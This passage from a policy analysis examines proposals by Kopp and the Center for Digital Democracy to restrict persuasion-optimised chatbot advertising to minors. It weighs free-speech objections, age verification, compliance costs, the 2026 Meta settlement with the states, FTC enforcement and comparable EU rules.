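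Kopp defends most of the other rules as regulating how a product works, like safety standards for cars. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers California treated the state's limits on addictive feeds for minors as rules about design. In March 2026 the court held that a law does not restrict speech merely because it covers services that children are likely to use.

Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, rejects that kind of reasoning. In a statement quoted by Roll Call about the House bill, she said the government can go after people who use a service to cause harm, but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech".

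The appeals court's rulings help Kopp in California, but a chatbot is a harder case than a feed. Because a chatbot writes the words itself instead of ordering other people's posts, a rule about how it may recommend a product comes close to a rule about what it may say.

### What would the rules forbid, and for whom?

Kopp wants to stop systems from "optimizing for persuadability", which means predicting which users will respond to which approach and exploiting that prediction. Most online ad systems do something like this. For example, a shop that shows its sunscreen ad to people who clicked on similar ads is predicting who will respond, but few people would call that manipulation.

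Kopp says Meta's and Google's automated ad tools assess people's susceptibility whenever they select who sees an ad, whatever the companies call it. Kopp also says the banned capabilities listed are only examples. This leaves unclear whether a company could test two versions of an ad on 16-year-olds.

Kopp replies that courts struck down earlier child-safety rules because they were vague, not because they regulated design, so lawmakers should define their terms clearly. That seems right, but writing clear definitions is the hardest part. A ban on using inferred emotions to sell things would be easier to apply, at least where the system produces an explicit estimate of emotion that an auditor could find.

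Working out who is a minor is also a problem. Many child-protection laws apply only once a company knows that a particular user is a child. Roll Call reports that Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said the House bill's version of this test would push services towards checking passports or scanning faces. EFF wants the Senate to reject the bill. McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, described it as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging.

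Kopp expects the effects test to take age verification out of the debate, because a company would answer for its whole audience rather than for each user. This is only partly convincing, because a company can estimate its audience's ages with a survey, but it can't keep ad profiles out of minors' chats unless it knows which users are minors or gives everyone the same protection.

The test may also miss the biggest services. Kopp would shift the burden of proof when a system reaches minors in "disproportionate numbers". A chatbot that the whole population uses could have millions of teenage users without reaching teenagers disproportionately. Elsewhere Kopp refers to systems that reach "large numbers of children", which would cover that chatbot. Lawmakers would have to choose between the two wordings.

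### Costs and industry codes

Advertising pays for free services, and OpenAI presented its ads as part of expanding access to ChatGPT. A ban that covered only minors would not affect revenue from adults. Its cost would depend on whether ads could still respond to the conversation, as when an ad for maths tutoring appears next to a question about algebra. The CHATBOT Act, a 2026 Senate bill, would allow marketing that responds to a user's latest prompt. Kopp criticises this exception because a chatbot can do much of its persuading within one conversation.

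The audits and assessments would probably hurt small companies more than Meta, because the expense would be a larger share of their income. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but a small company can still have many teenage users.

Industry codes would be cheaper than binding rules, and a trade body can revise its code whenever products change. The children's advertising unit of BBB National Programs published a guide to the risks of generative AI in October 2025, and the Interactive Advertising Bureau published a disclosure framework in January 2026. Kopp objects that the guide ignores how AI systems optimise advertising. The framework requires disclosure only when AI "materially" affects authenticity, and the industry decides what counts as material.

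These are reasonable complaints about two voluntary codes, but Kopp also rejects safe harbors in law, which may go too far. An arrangement like COPPA's, in which the FTC must approve industry programmes, could help clarify terms like "persuadability", which a legislature is unlikely to define well enough on its own.

### What existing law got from Meta

Some opponents of new rules think existing consumer law is enough. CDD gives this view a little support by arguing in its letter that Meta's chatbot advertising appears to break that law already.

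States sued Meta in 2023 under COPPA and state consumer protection laws, alleging that Facebook and Instagram drove compulsive use by young people and that Meta misled the public about the risks. On 26 August 2026, during the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal with 29 of the states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

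Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The higher figure depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making their own payments (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the main changes. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide like counts from them, remove cosmetic surgery filters and offer a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will check compliance. None of the listed terms limits advertising.

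Kopp welcomed these changes but said in a statement from the Center for Digital Democracy that the settlement covered "the features of Meta's platforms but not the engine that drives them", by which Kopp meant advertising. Kopp calculated that $17 billion over ten years equals about ten days of Meta's profit each year. If TikTok and YouTube don't go along, the figure will be closer to seven days.

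EPIC also found that the settlement left Meta's data practices unchanged, and that many of its terms overlapped with state laws or with protections Meta already claimed to offer. New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the settlement lacked the ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors that his state had won in court.

Calvert (2026) reasonably cautions in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. The states also sued two years before Meta announced that it would use chats for advertising, so it is not surprising that the settlement doesn't cover that practice.

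Existing law clearly achieved a lot here, perhaps more than a new statute could. Jackson reports that some observers doubt the terms would survive constitutional scrutiny if a law imposed them. But the case took three years and binds one company, which is Kopp's main reason for wanting general rules.

### Asking a hostile FTC to act

CDD's demands on the FTC are hard to reconcile with its low opinion of the agency. In his pricing comment, Chester blames "one-party rule" at the FTC, calls for Congress to investigate it, and warns that a failure to act would show "industry capture" or a complete failure to pursue its mission. The October 2025 letter calls the delay over Meta's order indefensible. If CDD is right about the FTC, giving the agency more power might achieve little, and an unfriendly commission could use a flexible standard such as Kopp's effects test to excuse companies.

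Chester's charge of capture is conditional, though, and the record is mixed. The letter cites an inquiry into companion chatbots that the FTC had opened the month before. The 2019 YouTube settlement, which followed a CDD complaint, also came under President Trump. That settlement rested on COPPA and suggests CDD can get results from an agency it distrusts, but has a better chance when the rule is clear.

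Kopp's proposals partly get around the problem by relying on the states, whose officials don't answer to the federal government. Kopp considers Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act the strongest federal proposal. It would ban chatbot ads to minors and let state attorneys general and private individuals, as well as the FTC, sue violators. Private lawsuits would make enforcement less dependent on who runs the agency, but they would also make a vague rule more burdensome, since anyone could test its meaning in court.

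### The European ban

European Union law already includes a version of Kopp's minimum demand. The Digital Services Act forbids an online platform from showing users ads based on profiling with their personal data when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that they are minors. The law does not require platforms to collect extra data to find out, and it exempts small companies.

The European rule therefore depends on what the platform knows, which is the weakness Kopp wants to remove. It also covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, which describes Instagram better than a stand-alone chatbot. But European law treats using personal data as processing even if the company stores nothing, so some of the cohort-level inference that worries Kopp may already count as profiling.

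The EU's AI Act comes closer to Kopp's approach because it bans some uses of AI outright, including exploiting people's vulnerability due to age. But that ban applies only where the AI distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Kopp notes that the official guidance also protects "lawful persuasion", which leaves most AI advertising outside the ban.
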